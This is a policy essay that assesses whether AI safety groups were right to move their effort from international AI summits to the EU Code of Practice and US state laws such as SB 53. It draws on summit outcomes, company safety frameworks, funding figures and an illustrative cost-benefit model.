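# From global AI summits to the EU Code of Practice and US state laws: was the shift in AI safety effort justified?

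## November 2023 to February 2025: what the AI summits produced, and what changed in Paris

Since 2023 governments have tried several ways to limit the most severe risks from artificial intelligence (AI), namely that AI systems could help people build biological weapons or mount large cyberattacks, or could escape human control. These risks come mainly from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For fifteen months from November 2023, the main forum for discussing the risks was a series of international summits, first at Bletchley Park in England, then in Seoul, then in Paris. At the Paris summit in February 2025, safety lost its central place on the agenda, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the final statement. Much of the work on severe risks then went into the European Union's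 AI rules and US state laws.

Governments share this work with funders, policy groups, researchers and advocates outside the companies. These safety contributors draft proposals, brief officials, study models and pay others to do the same. They are few and their money is limited, so a group that can hire one more person usually has to choose between diplomacy, EU rules and a state bill. Whether the move after Paris was sensible depends first on what each of these can do to a developer that would rather not cooperate.

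### Diplomacy, EU rules and state laws

Diplomacy here means the intergovernmental AI summits that began at Bletchley Park, along with their declarations and the voluntary pledges that companies made there. The host government sets the agenda, the governments attending decide what to sign, and each company decides what to promise. A company that breaks its pledge risks only embarrassment. Summits are attractive for their reach, since they can get China and the United States to sign the same declaration, which no legislature can do.

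In the EU, the decision lies with the Union's lawmakers and then with the European Commission. The AI Act, the EU's general AI law, puts duties on companies that offer a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, which can do many different tasks and be built into other firms' products. Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, which EU law presumes possible above 10^25 operations of training compute. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that a provider can show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice. Signatories must then send a safety framework, their written plan for finding, measuring and reducing severe risks from their models, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. Signing is voluntary, but the duties are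 mandatory, and the Commission can fine a provider that breaks them.

US states can act without waiting for the federal government. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Stelling and colleagues write that developers can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, but that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. New York followed with its RAISE Act. Congress can override such state laws, which is known as preemption.

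A rule is binding here if developers change what they do to avoid the legal consequences of breaking it. By that test, diplomacy is the weakest of the three approaches. Regional law has a different weakness, which is that several jurisdictions regulate the same developers under separate rules with no common authority. But in February 2025, anyone choosing among the three could only compare diplomacy's known results with what the other two might achieve. The Code of Practice was still a draft, the AI Act's duties for GPAI models had not begun to apply, and no US state had a frontier safety law.

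### Bletchley and Seoul

The first summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The British hosts capped attendance at 100 people from 30 countries, according to *France’s AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. The summit produced the Bletchley Declaration. Torchio's *The Paris Summit* (2025), written for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, reports that 28 countries agreed to it, including China and the United States. The EU also agreed. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) opens with the shared view that AI should be safe, "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". In it, the signatories affirmed that frontier developers bear "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, including through testing and evaluation. They "encouraged" those developers, but did not require them,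 to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities.

On the second day, a smaller group discussed testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, but not China, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems for testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not given the UK's new testing institute that access by late April 2024. The responsible British department told Computer Weekly that the new agreements "speak for themselves" when asked whether voluntary promises were enough and when mandatory ones would come.

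That institute came out of the Bletchley summit. The UK and the United States set up the first AI safety institutes, public bodies that evaluate models, do safety research and advise governments but cannot regulate. Torchio records that Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France and Canada later launched their own, while the EU gave the role to its AI Office. Participants at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He presented an interim version in Seoul. The finished International AI Safety Report, which had more than a hundred contributors, came out shortly before the Paris summit.

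The Seoul summit, on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced the Seoul Declaration and a wider Ministerial Statement. Ten countries and the EU agreed to the Declaration, according to the list of signatories in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China took part in the summit but did not sign, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, notes. Twenty-seven countries and the EU backed the Ministerial Statement, again without China. According to a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, its signatories aimed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI before the French summit. These would define when a model's capabilities, such as helping someone acquire chemical or biological weapons or evading human oversight, would pose a severe risk. If governments had finished that task, companies would have had a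 common standard to measure themselves against. The statement's signatories also promised to support further editions of the scientific report, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

The best-known result of the Seoul summit was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Four more joined later (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA). The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows its last additions on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

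*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, contains eight numbered promises. Each company agreed to assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. It also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples. It had to describe how it would keep risks below those thresholds, including by securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model. If mitigations could not keep risks below the thresholds, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The other promises cover investment in better methods, internal responsibility, public transparency, and explaining what part outsiders play in checking the company's work.

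Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks "by the upcoming AI Summit in France". It also promised to tell the public about any later change in its approach and the reasons for it. The text names no body to judge whether companies have kept these promises and sets no penalty for breaking them.

### What the signatories delivered

Several groups have since counted the frameworks, and their counts are consistent. In September 2024, only four companies had published one (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic), according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). By about March 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had eleven. It marked xAI's entry as a draft and listed NVIDIA as having published nothing. NVIDIA then published its framework, and the March edition of METR's *Common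 Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve.

The number of developers with a public framework has stayed at twelve. A December 2025 copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Counting these two, eight of the twenty signatories had defaulted. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives the same figure and notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still found twelve developers with a public framework in September 2026.

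Eight companies published between September 2024 and March 2025, around the deadline, and no others have in the eighteen months since. This timing suggests that companies with no legal reason to act did so because governments and journalists would be checking on a known date. It may also be that only those eight ever meant to publish, in which case a second deadline would have achieved little. This was never tested, because the Paris hosts did not ask companies to account for what they had done.

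The companies did worse under a stricter standard. Days after the deadline, The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, graded the original sixteen companies. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise, six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-, according to the press release *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). Meta was among the ten, although it had published a framework.

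The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows where the documents fall short of the Seoul text. METR recorded which elements each of the twelve contained, and most of those elements correspond closely to a Seoul promise:

| Seoul promise | Nearest element in METR's count | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment and during training | Set timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 |
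| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Mitigate risks in the model's use | Deployment mitigations | 12 |
| Secure unreleased model weights | Model weight security | 11 |
| Do not deploy if mitigations fail | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Do not develop if mitigations fail | Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Assign internal responsibility | Accountability | 12 |

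The promise to stop developing a model demands the most of a company, and it appears in the fewest frameworks. Eight of the twenty signatories have put it in writing.

Even where the element is present, the wording is often loose. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the risk-management nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Several wrote that they "may consider" a major step such as a pause, or would take it "as appropriate", so an outsider could not predict what they would do or tell afterwards whether they had done it. The criteria come from aviation, nuclear power and similar industries with decades of practice, so low scores are unsurprising in such a young field. It is more telling that a company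 could have scored 54% by adopting the best existing practice of its peers on every criterion. Signatories could have written better frameworks in 2025, but none had a strong enough reason to do so.

The companies also changed their commitments, often without saying so. In 2026 Zhu compared every public version of the twelve frameworks with the companies' changelogs and announcements, and found that the companies had failed to identify 64% of the material changes, or 30% if mentioning the general class of commitment is enough. Either figure is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to explain changes in public. More importantly, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as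 capabilities grow* (2026). These four companies had done the most to fulfil the Seoul promise on paper. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) placed the French company Mistral last for safety and failed xAI and DeepSeek as well.

The Midas grades and METR's first lists were available to anyone choosing in early 2025, although the findings of 2026 were not. The grades and lists already indicated, as the later findings did, that a summit could get most leading developers to publish a document but had little influence over its contents.

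### Paris, 10 and 11 February 2025

France renamed the AI Safety Summit the AI Action Summit, and by "action" the hosts largely meant adoption and investment. India co-hosted the event, which drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. The programme covered trust in AI and its global governance alongside jobs, culture, innovation and public-interest AI. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France.

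The Seoul deadline fell on the same two days. After the summit, the British defence think tank RUSI published *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet of SaferAI. It reports that the programme had no session in which companies would account for their frameworks, and that the hosts sidelined the scientists behind the International AI Safety Report. Banners in the main hall advertised "AI Science, not Science Fiction". CSIS adds that many of the companies had met their commitment by then, but none presented its framework at the event, and they used the stage for new products instead.

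US Vice President JD Vance gave the speech that most people remember. He said he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He made four main points, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025): American AI would remain the world's standard, excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off", AI must be free of ideological bias, and it should create jobs for American workers. He also said that some foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, which America "cannot and will not accept". His examples were two EU laws, the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and the GDPR, which covers data protection. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) treated the speech as a rebuke to Europe,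 and admirers read it the same way. In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, welcomed the speech as a "full-throated rejection" of European-style rules.

The summit ended with a Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence. Reported counts of its signatories range from 57 to 61. Late additions may partly explain this, since Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported on the day that the French presidency had said more countries could still join. The official copy on the Canadian Prime Minister's website lists 60 signatories, made up of 58 countries, including China, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission.

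That text sets out six priorities, from access to AI in poorer countries to environmental sustainability. One of them includes "safe" in a list of seven adjectives. The concrete measures are a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on employment. The signatories commended the role of the Bletchley and Seoul summits and said that they "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The text does not mention the shared thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to have ready, and it sets no deadline for companies to report again.

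Britain and the United States had different reasons for not signing the statement. According to CSIS, a British spokesperson told the Financial Times that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with harder questions of national security. Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* reports that London cited the "national interest". Washington's reasons are known only at second hand. CSIS reports discomfort with multilateralism and with the language on inclusivity, diversity and the environment, while Torchio reports objections to references to existential risk, environmental impact and a role for the United Nations. The published statement contains nothing on existential risk, so that objection, if correctly reported, must have concerned a draft or the general direction of the talks.

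Observers disagreed about the reasons for the British refusal. RUSI's commentators thought it could mean that the UK still wanted to defend the Bletchley legacy, since it continued to fund its institute. Three scholars at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI thought the UK was aligning itself with Washington and preferred lighter regulation than the EU's. The spokesperson's statement supports the first interpretation slightly better, because the spokesperson called for more on security and governance. The government could have had both motives, but either way, the country that founded the summit series did not support its latest text.

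### Was Paris a missed opportunity?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute had urged countries not to sign the declaration. Torchio pointed out that it had no substantial commitment on safety even though the scientific report was already available, and RUSI's commentators called the event a setback for global risk management. These critics objected to the timing. Governments chose to compete over investment while capabilities were rising quickly, developers themselves were warning of misuse and accidents, and researchers could not yet reliably control these systems.

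Others welcomed the summit's move away from the safety agenda. A commentary on eTrade for all, a website for trade and development policy, called the summit a success because it moved attention from "speculative long-term risks" to jobs, market concentration and the public good. It quoted with approval Vance's suspicion that large companies ask for safety rules to keep out competitors. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green also welcomed the move away from "AI safety" rhetoric and its focus on existential threats. They preferred the Paris agenda of human rights, sustainability and work, but thought governments had missed a chance because the leading democracies failed to find a common approach to regulation.

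The two sides largely agree about what happened. eTrade for all is, if anything, blunter than the critics, explaining that to "note" a commitment in diplomatic language falls just short of ignoring it. The disagreement is about whether severe risks from frontier models deserve the limited time of heads of government. The defence of Paris mostly assumes that they don't by calling those risks speculative, while the critics could point to the report by a hundred scientists and to warnings from the developers. The suspicion about incumbents has more substance, although it fits a licensing scheme better than a company's promise to publish its own safety plan.

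The dispute changes little for safety contributors, who aim to reduce severe risks. A summit that serves other good purposes is still a worse place to do that. The remaining argument for staying is that the summits brought many countries together. The Paris statement had the support of 58 countries, compared with ten for the Seoul Declaration, and a wide membership might be useful if safety ever returned to the agenda. Torchio, for all her criticism, considered the summits "the best hope" for international coordination on AI safety. CSIS, however, noted that the wider membership made consensus much harder to reach.

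### The position in March 2025

The scientific report was the most secure of the summits' outputs. It depended more on Bengio and his contributors than on any one host country, and the states that met in Seoul had promised to support later editions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) appeared a year after the Paris summit.

The safety institutes survived, but their purpose was less certain. Days after the summit, the UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and rumours in Paris suggested that the American one would also drop "safety" from its name. The UK continued to fund its institute, and China announced its own body, which works differently. People working on AI safety could reasonably expect technical cooperation to continue, but they could not assume that the American institute would press developers, since the US administration had just promised to leave developers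 alone.

Shared thresholds and efforts to hold companies publicly to account no longer had any sponsors, and both needed a host willing to put them on the agenda. The next summit was expected to be in India, and some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits and relying on existing forums such as the UN's scientific panel on AI. RUSI's commentators suggested splitting future summits into two tracks, one for frontier risk and one for the broader public interest, or founding a new forum if that failed, but either plan needed a government to take it up.

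In Paris, Vance had aimed his threat at European regulation, so a contributor who moved from summit diplomacy to EU regulation would face the same opponent. Tasioulas and colleagues already doubted the Brussels effect, in which EU rules spread beyond the EU because companies apply them everywhere or other legislatures copy them. They thought American pressure was pushing Europe towards deregulation in the short term, and cited the EU's decision to abandon its planned AI Liability Directive. RUSI's commentators, however, found "promising advances" in the first drafts of the Code of Practice, and Torchio wanted Europe to stand firm on enforcement.

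Twelve companies had published safety frameworks, but no one with any authority was now asking to see them. Of everything the summits produced, the frameworks were the easiest for a regulator to take over, because a regulator can require such a document, read it and compare it with what the company does. The drafters of the Code were already working on risk management for the same models, so a safety contributor could leave the summits in March 2025 and keep working on the most useful thing they had produced. In Brussels, a company might also one day have to answer for what it had written.

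## 2025: where safety organisations put their effort after Paris, and the reasoning for it

In 2025 several of the best-known safety groups worked on the EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It is much harder to show that they gave up diplomacy to do so, because their accounts rarely divide spending by jurisdiction. The field's budget was also growing so fast that a group could add someone in Brussels without taking anyone off international work.

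### Money and staff

Most of the money comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and is funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025. The next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, directed about $60 million. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives a narrower total that covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field). By that measure, its commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expected them to pass $1 billion in 2026.

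These totals don't separate out the money that went to Brussels, state capitals or diplomacy. A good part of the growth was in research. Technical safety grants rose from $46 million to $157 million in a year, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). In governance, Coefficient Giving largely let applicants choose the venue. Its *Request for Proposals*, which closed in January 2026, offered typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year and accepted projects on policy, law or international coordination. The funder's clearest commitment to a particular place was to Washington, where it hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work.

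One of Longview's funds also supported work on frontier AI governance in the United States and Europe, and some of its grantees arranged discussions between the United States and China on AI and arms control, according to the fund's appeal to donors, *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. Longview described US policy advocacy as underfunded.

The Future of Life Institute is the easiest group to track before and after the Paris summit. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2026) shows that it spent $17.4 million in the year before Paris, including $5.3 million on policy research, outreach and advocacy. The institute does not break that sum down by jurisdiction, but its staff list included a director of US policy, an EU researcher and an "AI Safety Summit Lead". Its US work that year focused on SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier safety law. It also gave $250,000 to Encode, a youth-led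 group that later helped promote SB 53.

After Paris, the Future of Life Institute still put at least some effort into international diplomacy, alongside its work in the US and Brussels. *RAISE-ing the Bar for AI Companies*, an issue of its newsletter, explained how readers in New York could support the RAISE Act. According to the institute's *Policy and Research*, most of its policy work is in Washington, California, Brussels and the UN's offices in New York and Geneva, and its projects still include AI summits and a global AI agreement. Imane Bello, its summit lead in 2024, co-wrote two papers on international cooperation published in November and December 2025.

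Encode and Secure AI Project are better examples of a commitment to the states. Both sponsored SB 53, according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that works with the legislator to promote a bill. Encode also says it helped pass the RAISE Act and a later Illinois law, SB 315, which requires outside audits of developers' safety practices. Nick Beckstead, who spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, leads Secure AI Project. It does not disclose its donors, as the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* points out, so outsiders cannot tell how much safety money has gone into state campaigns through it. The Future of Life Institute reported in its newsletter issue on the RAISE Act that AI billionaires on the other side were backing a new super PAC, a committee that can spend without limit on American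 elections.

In Brussels, the best-documented case is the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* records that its core staff grew from 20 to 28 that year. Its director, Christoph Winter, advised the AI Office on legal aspects of the Code and testified before the European Parliament, while its American team published on US policy and spoke to the press about preemption. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, had the equivalent of 35 full-time staff in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*, but they also covered biotechnology and other fields. GovAI, a research centre with a new office in London, planned instead to expand its presence in Washington, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

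Other groups stayed partly involved in diplomacy. The Future Society, a governance nonprofit, appeared in press coverage in September 2025 of both the EU's rules for powerful models and the campaign at the UN for "red lines", or limits that AI must never cross, according to its *Press room*. Participants at its annual conference that year discussed red lines and called for international cooperation and "sustained political will", according to its *2025 Athens Roundtable Report*. The British government also continued to pay for the International AI Safety Report. In April 2025 it published its plan to contract an outside organisation to deliver the next edition, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *International Resource* (2025), and a contract award notice followed in May.

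The field appears to have grown, with much of the visible new governance work going into law. There is little sign that organisations retreated from diplomacy, although its share of the total effort probably fell. That is still a choice about priorities, because organisations could have hired people for international work instead of new lawyers in Brussels or lobbyists in Sacramento.

### How much of this did Paris cause?

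California's effort began a year before the Paris summit. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, to be able to shut the model down, and to submit to outside audits, according to a later California State Assembly analysis. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, he told a working group to study the problem and recommend an approach. The group reported in March 2025, and its report became the basis of SB 53, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. The report came out a month after Paris, but Newsom had requested it before the summit, so Encode and its allies would very likely have returned to Sacramento in 2025 even if the summit had gone well.

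The EU's timetable also predates the summit. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and drafting of the Code began that year. On 28 January 2025, two weeks before Paris, Euronews reported that the Commission's experts were working towards publication in April. Bird & Bird's *AI Act from timelines to tensions* (2025) gives the expected date as 2 May and attributes the delay to stakeholders' disagreements about the Code's scope and enforceability. The Commission published the Code in July, just before the Act's duties for GPAI models began to apply in August. Anyone who wanted to influence the text had to do it in the first half of 2025, regardless of the outcome in Paris. Some of that spring's effort in Brussels was therefore a response to a deadline, and is weak evidence of how groups ranked Brussels against diplomacy.

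The lack of federal action was another reason safety organisations turned to the states. The nonprofit Fathom spent 2025 looking for state lawmakers to introduce bills under which independent panels would certify AI systems, and companies that met the standard would gain some legal immunity. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) attributed the idea's appeal to growing certainty that the federal government would not meaningfully regulate AI. Legislators in at least four states introduced such bills, according to Pluribus News' *California nonprofit pushes voluntary AI safety certification legislation*, which describes the scheme as an alternative to state regulation of developers. Fathom's campaign therefore does not fit well into an account of a move from Paris to binding law, because it went to the states in response to inaction by Congress and proposed voluntary certification.

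The preference for law over pledges also predated Paris. Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, had responded to the Seoul commitments by warning that "goodwill alone is not sufficient". After Paris, the institute's co-founder Max Tegmark argued that governments should have turned those commitments into requirements to test systems before release and share the results, according to Deccan Herald's *Paris Summit’s AI pinky promises aren’t enough*. Both men wanted binding rules, and Tegmark still wanted governments to agree on them internationally.

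Paris did weaken the case for summit work. Civil society groups that had been enthusiastic after Bletchley came away with what CSIS called "extreme disappointment", and no host had set another date on which companies would have to account for themselves. A group thinking of hiring a second summit specialist in March 2025 had no obvious task for that person. The summit therefore explains why diplomacy attracted little new effort better than it explains the growth in Brussels and the states, most of which was already under way or followed a legislative calendar. Showing that Paris had a larger effect would require records of people who changed jobs or grants that changed purpose after February 2025, which the published accounts do not contain.

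### A rule for the next hire

Whether the allocation was a good use of scarce effort does not depend on what caused it. Coefficient Giving's chief executive describes a standard way to judge such choices. The funder has historically been "marginalist", meaning it tries to make each additional dollar do about the same amount of good wherever it goes, and moves money to an area that offers more.

 By that test, what matters is how much good one more person would do in each place, and the good that the whole field has already done there is beside the point. Coefficient Giving applies the idea across its funds, but it works equally well for a choice between Brussels, Sacramento and a summit:

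The value of the next unit of effort is the product of four factors: how much it changes the chance of a better rule, the share of frontier development the rule reaches, the chance that developers comply, and how much risk falls if they do.

Suppose that the unit is one experienced person for one year. All the numbers in this table are invented, to show how the rule works:

| | Summit diplomacy | EU rules | US state laws |
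|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the chance of a better rule | 0.5% | 2% | 3% |
| Share of frontier development reached | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Chance of compliance | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Risk reduction if obeyed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value | 0.00045 | 0.007 | 0.0096 |

Diplomacy has the widest reach but still comes last. An extra person does about 16 times as much good in Brussels, and 21 times as much in a state capital, as in diplomacy. This is because diplomacy is much less likely to produce a rule, and companies are much less likely to obey one if it does. Its advantage in reach is small by comparison, since even a summit that bound every developer in the world could only raise reach from 90% to 100%.

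The table assumes that all three rules would reduce risk equally if developers obeyed them. A supporter of diplomacy would reject that, because an international deal might limit the training of dangerous models everywhere, while a state law might only make companies publish a plan and follow it. If the deal would reduce risk 20 times as much, the value of diplomacy rises to 0.009. The deal would have to reduce risk more than about 16 times as much for diplomacy to overtake the EU, and more than about 21 times as much to overtake the states.

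However, a deal that strong would also be harder to get. If one more person raises its chance by only 0.05%, a tenth of the original figure, its value drops to 0.0009. If inspections and penalties then raised compliance from 10% to 50%, the value would rise to 0.0045, still below both alternatives. The case for diplomacy therefore holds only if a deal would be far stronger than any regional law and one more person could improve its chances nearly as much as they could improve those of a modest declaration.

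The gap between the EU and the states is too small to be meaningful when the inputs are invented. It also depends heavily on preemption. The EU comes out ahead if the chance that federal action cancels the state laws is above 27%. Preemption was a real concern in 2025. In December the White House ordered federal agencies to discourage "burdensome" state AI laws, for example by withholding funds or suing, according to Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025*.

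### What the evidence of 2025 could settle

Reach was the easiest input to establish because it depends largely on the legal texts. SB 53 applies only to a few well-resourced companies that train the most advanced models, as Encode stressed when it promoted the bill, but those companies develop most frontier models. The EU's rules apply to providers whether or not they sign the Code. The main gap in both is developers, most obviously in China, that do not offer their models in these markets.

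The only real evidence on compliance in 2025 concerned the summits. Twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published a safety framework, so a compliance estimate of 10% may look too low. Raising it to 60% increases the value of diplomacy to 0.0027, still well under half the figure for the EU, and 60% is generous because it counts any published framework as compliance, however weak. There was no comparable evidence for the EU or the states because no regulator had yet tried to enforce a frontier safety rule. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) presents it as an encouraging sign that many companies complained about the Code but then signed it rather than risk non-compliance or damage to their reputation. However, the Seoul commitments had just shown that signing is a weak guide to later behaviour.

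The chance of getting a better rule is harder to measure than it looks. By the end of September 2025 the Commission had published the Code, and SB 53 had become law on 29 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Both efforts had succeeded, unlike summit diplomacy that year. But the formula depends on how much one more person added, and nobody can observe whether the bill would have passed without them. Advocates also have an obvious reason to overstate their own contribution. In *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation* (2025), the Future of Life Institute presented SB 53 as a landmark for the whole AI safety movement, and the institute's Michael Kleinman called for more legislation.

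SB 53 also shows that improving one input can worsen others. According to the California State Assembly analysis, legislators cut the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million during its passage, removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, and exempted risk assessments of models for internal use from public disclosure. These concessions probably helped the bill pass, but they also gave developers less reason to comply and reduced what compliance would achieve. Giving up penalties to make a law more likely to pass may therefore not increase its overall value.

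The evidence from 2025 settled least about risk reduction. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. If a law requires only what companies already do, most of its benefit comes from stopping them from doing less later. That could matter a good deal, given how freely companies have revised their voluntary promises. But it is a smaller benefit than SB 1047 was meant to bring, and no one in 2025 could measure either.

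The formula also treats each rule separately, although the rules cover the same companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #84* reports that OpenAI asked California to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. If California had agreed, work on the Code would have had more influence there, and a separate state text would have added less. Having two similar laws is still useful, because one may survive if a court or legislature removes the other. But a funder can't simply add 0.007 to 0.0096 and expect the full total.

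### People, contacts and crowding

People who know how to evaluate a model or write a safety framework can use that knowledge in Brussels, Sacramento or a summit working group. But someone who is valuable mainly because officials in a dozen foreign ministries trust them loses most of that trust by moving to a state legislature, and would need years to rebuild it after coming back.

The Center for AI Policy, a small group that lobbied Congress for strong safety legislation, appealed for donations after its traditional funders declined to continue. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, warned that closing within 30 days would damage the group's relationships with Congress and make it harder for later advocates to gain a hearing. The group has since run out of money and stopped most of its work. Green-Lowe had an interest in making the loss sound large, but his point applies equally to relationships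 with diplomats. A funder that drops a team for two years and then changes its mind has to pay for a new one, which will start with fewer contacts.

Crowding, by contrast, is a reason not to send everyone to the same place. The AI Office needed a limited number of legal advisers on the Code, and once Winter and others were advising it, another lawyer had less to add. The drafting process was open to many participants, and Chatham House asked afterwards how regulators could keep an inclusive consultation from becoming overcrowded. It also reported complaints that the speed of drafting and the technical knowledge required had shut some people out. Both problems suggest that another organisation sending general comments would have achieved little, but one more specialist who could keep up with the drafts might have achieved a lot.

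Safety groups were shorter of specialists than of money. Coefficient Giving names staff time as the main limit on its own growth and says the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. By 2026 safety groups could probably have paid for diplomacy, which weakens a common defence of the shift, that they could no longer afford it. It is less clear whether they could have staffed it without taking good people away from work in Brussels or the US states.

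Judging one hire at a time can also entirely miss projects that depend on building a new team. In his 2025 letter, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving says that many of its best grants became possible only after it had recruited a founder or, in effect, built an organisation. A new diplomatic forum, such as RUSI's commentators proposed after Paris, would be that sort of project. The first person to work on it might achieve almost nothing alone, so the post would score near zero on the formula, yet a team of ten with a willing host government might achieve far more than ten times as much. The formula is still a reasonable guide for adding to established work in Brussels or Sacramento.

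### Short timelines

Where to put effort also depends on how soon dangerous AI might arrive. Coefficient Giving's chief executive admitted in March 2026 that people who expected very capable AI soon had predicted progress much better than he had. The funder set up a team to plan for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years, while diversifying the rest of its funding.

Short timelines favour rules that will apply soon. The EU's duties for GPAI models took effect in August 2025, whereas a treaty might take five years or more to negotiate. If there is an even chance that the most dangerous models arrive before the treaty, the optimistic figure for diplomacy halves from 0.009 to 0.0045. A law already in force loses much less of its expected value, though it loses some if the regulator needs several years to learn how to use its powers.

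Someone who expects dangerous models very soon could reasonably draw the opposite conclusion. A published safety framework or a law with a $1 million fine may do little to stop a developer that is racing to build one. On this view, only the American and Chinese governments could slow the race, so even a small chance of an agreement between them deserves more effort than a good chance of a modest law. The argument is coherent, but it supports direct talks between the two governments, of the sort that Longview's grantees arranged, much better than it supports another large summit. It also assumes that outsiders can influence those talks, and there was little evidence of that in 2025.

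### Keeping diplomacy alive

LawAI planned to emphasise "radical optionality" in 2026, meaning research and policy that preserve flexibility while the course of AI remains uncertain. Applied to summits, the idea can justify funding a small diplomatic team even if it achieves nothing in most years. Governments may suddenly want an agreement, perhaps after a serious accident, and would then turn to whoever has a workable draft and knows the officials involved.

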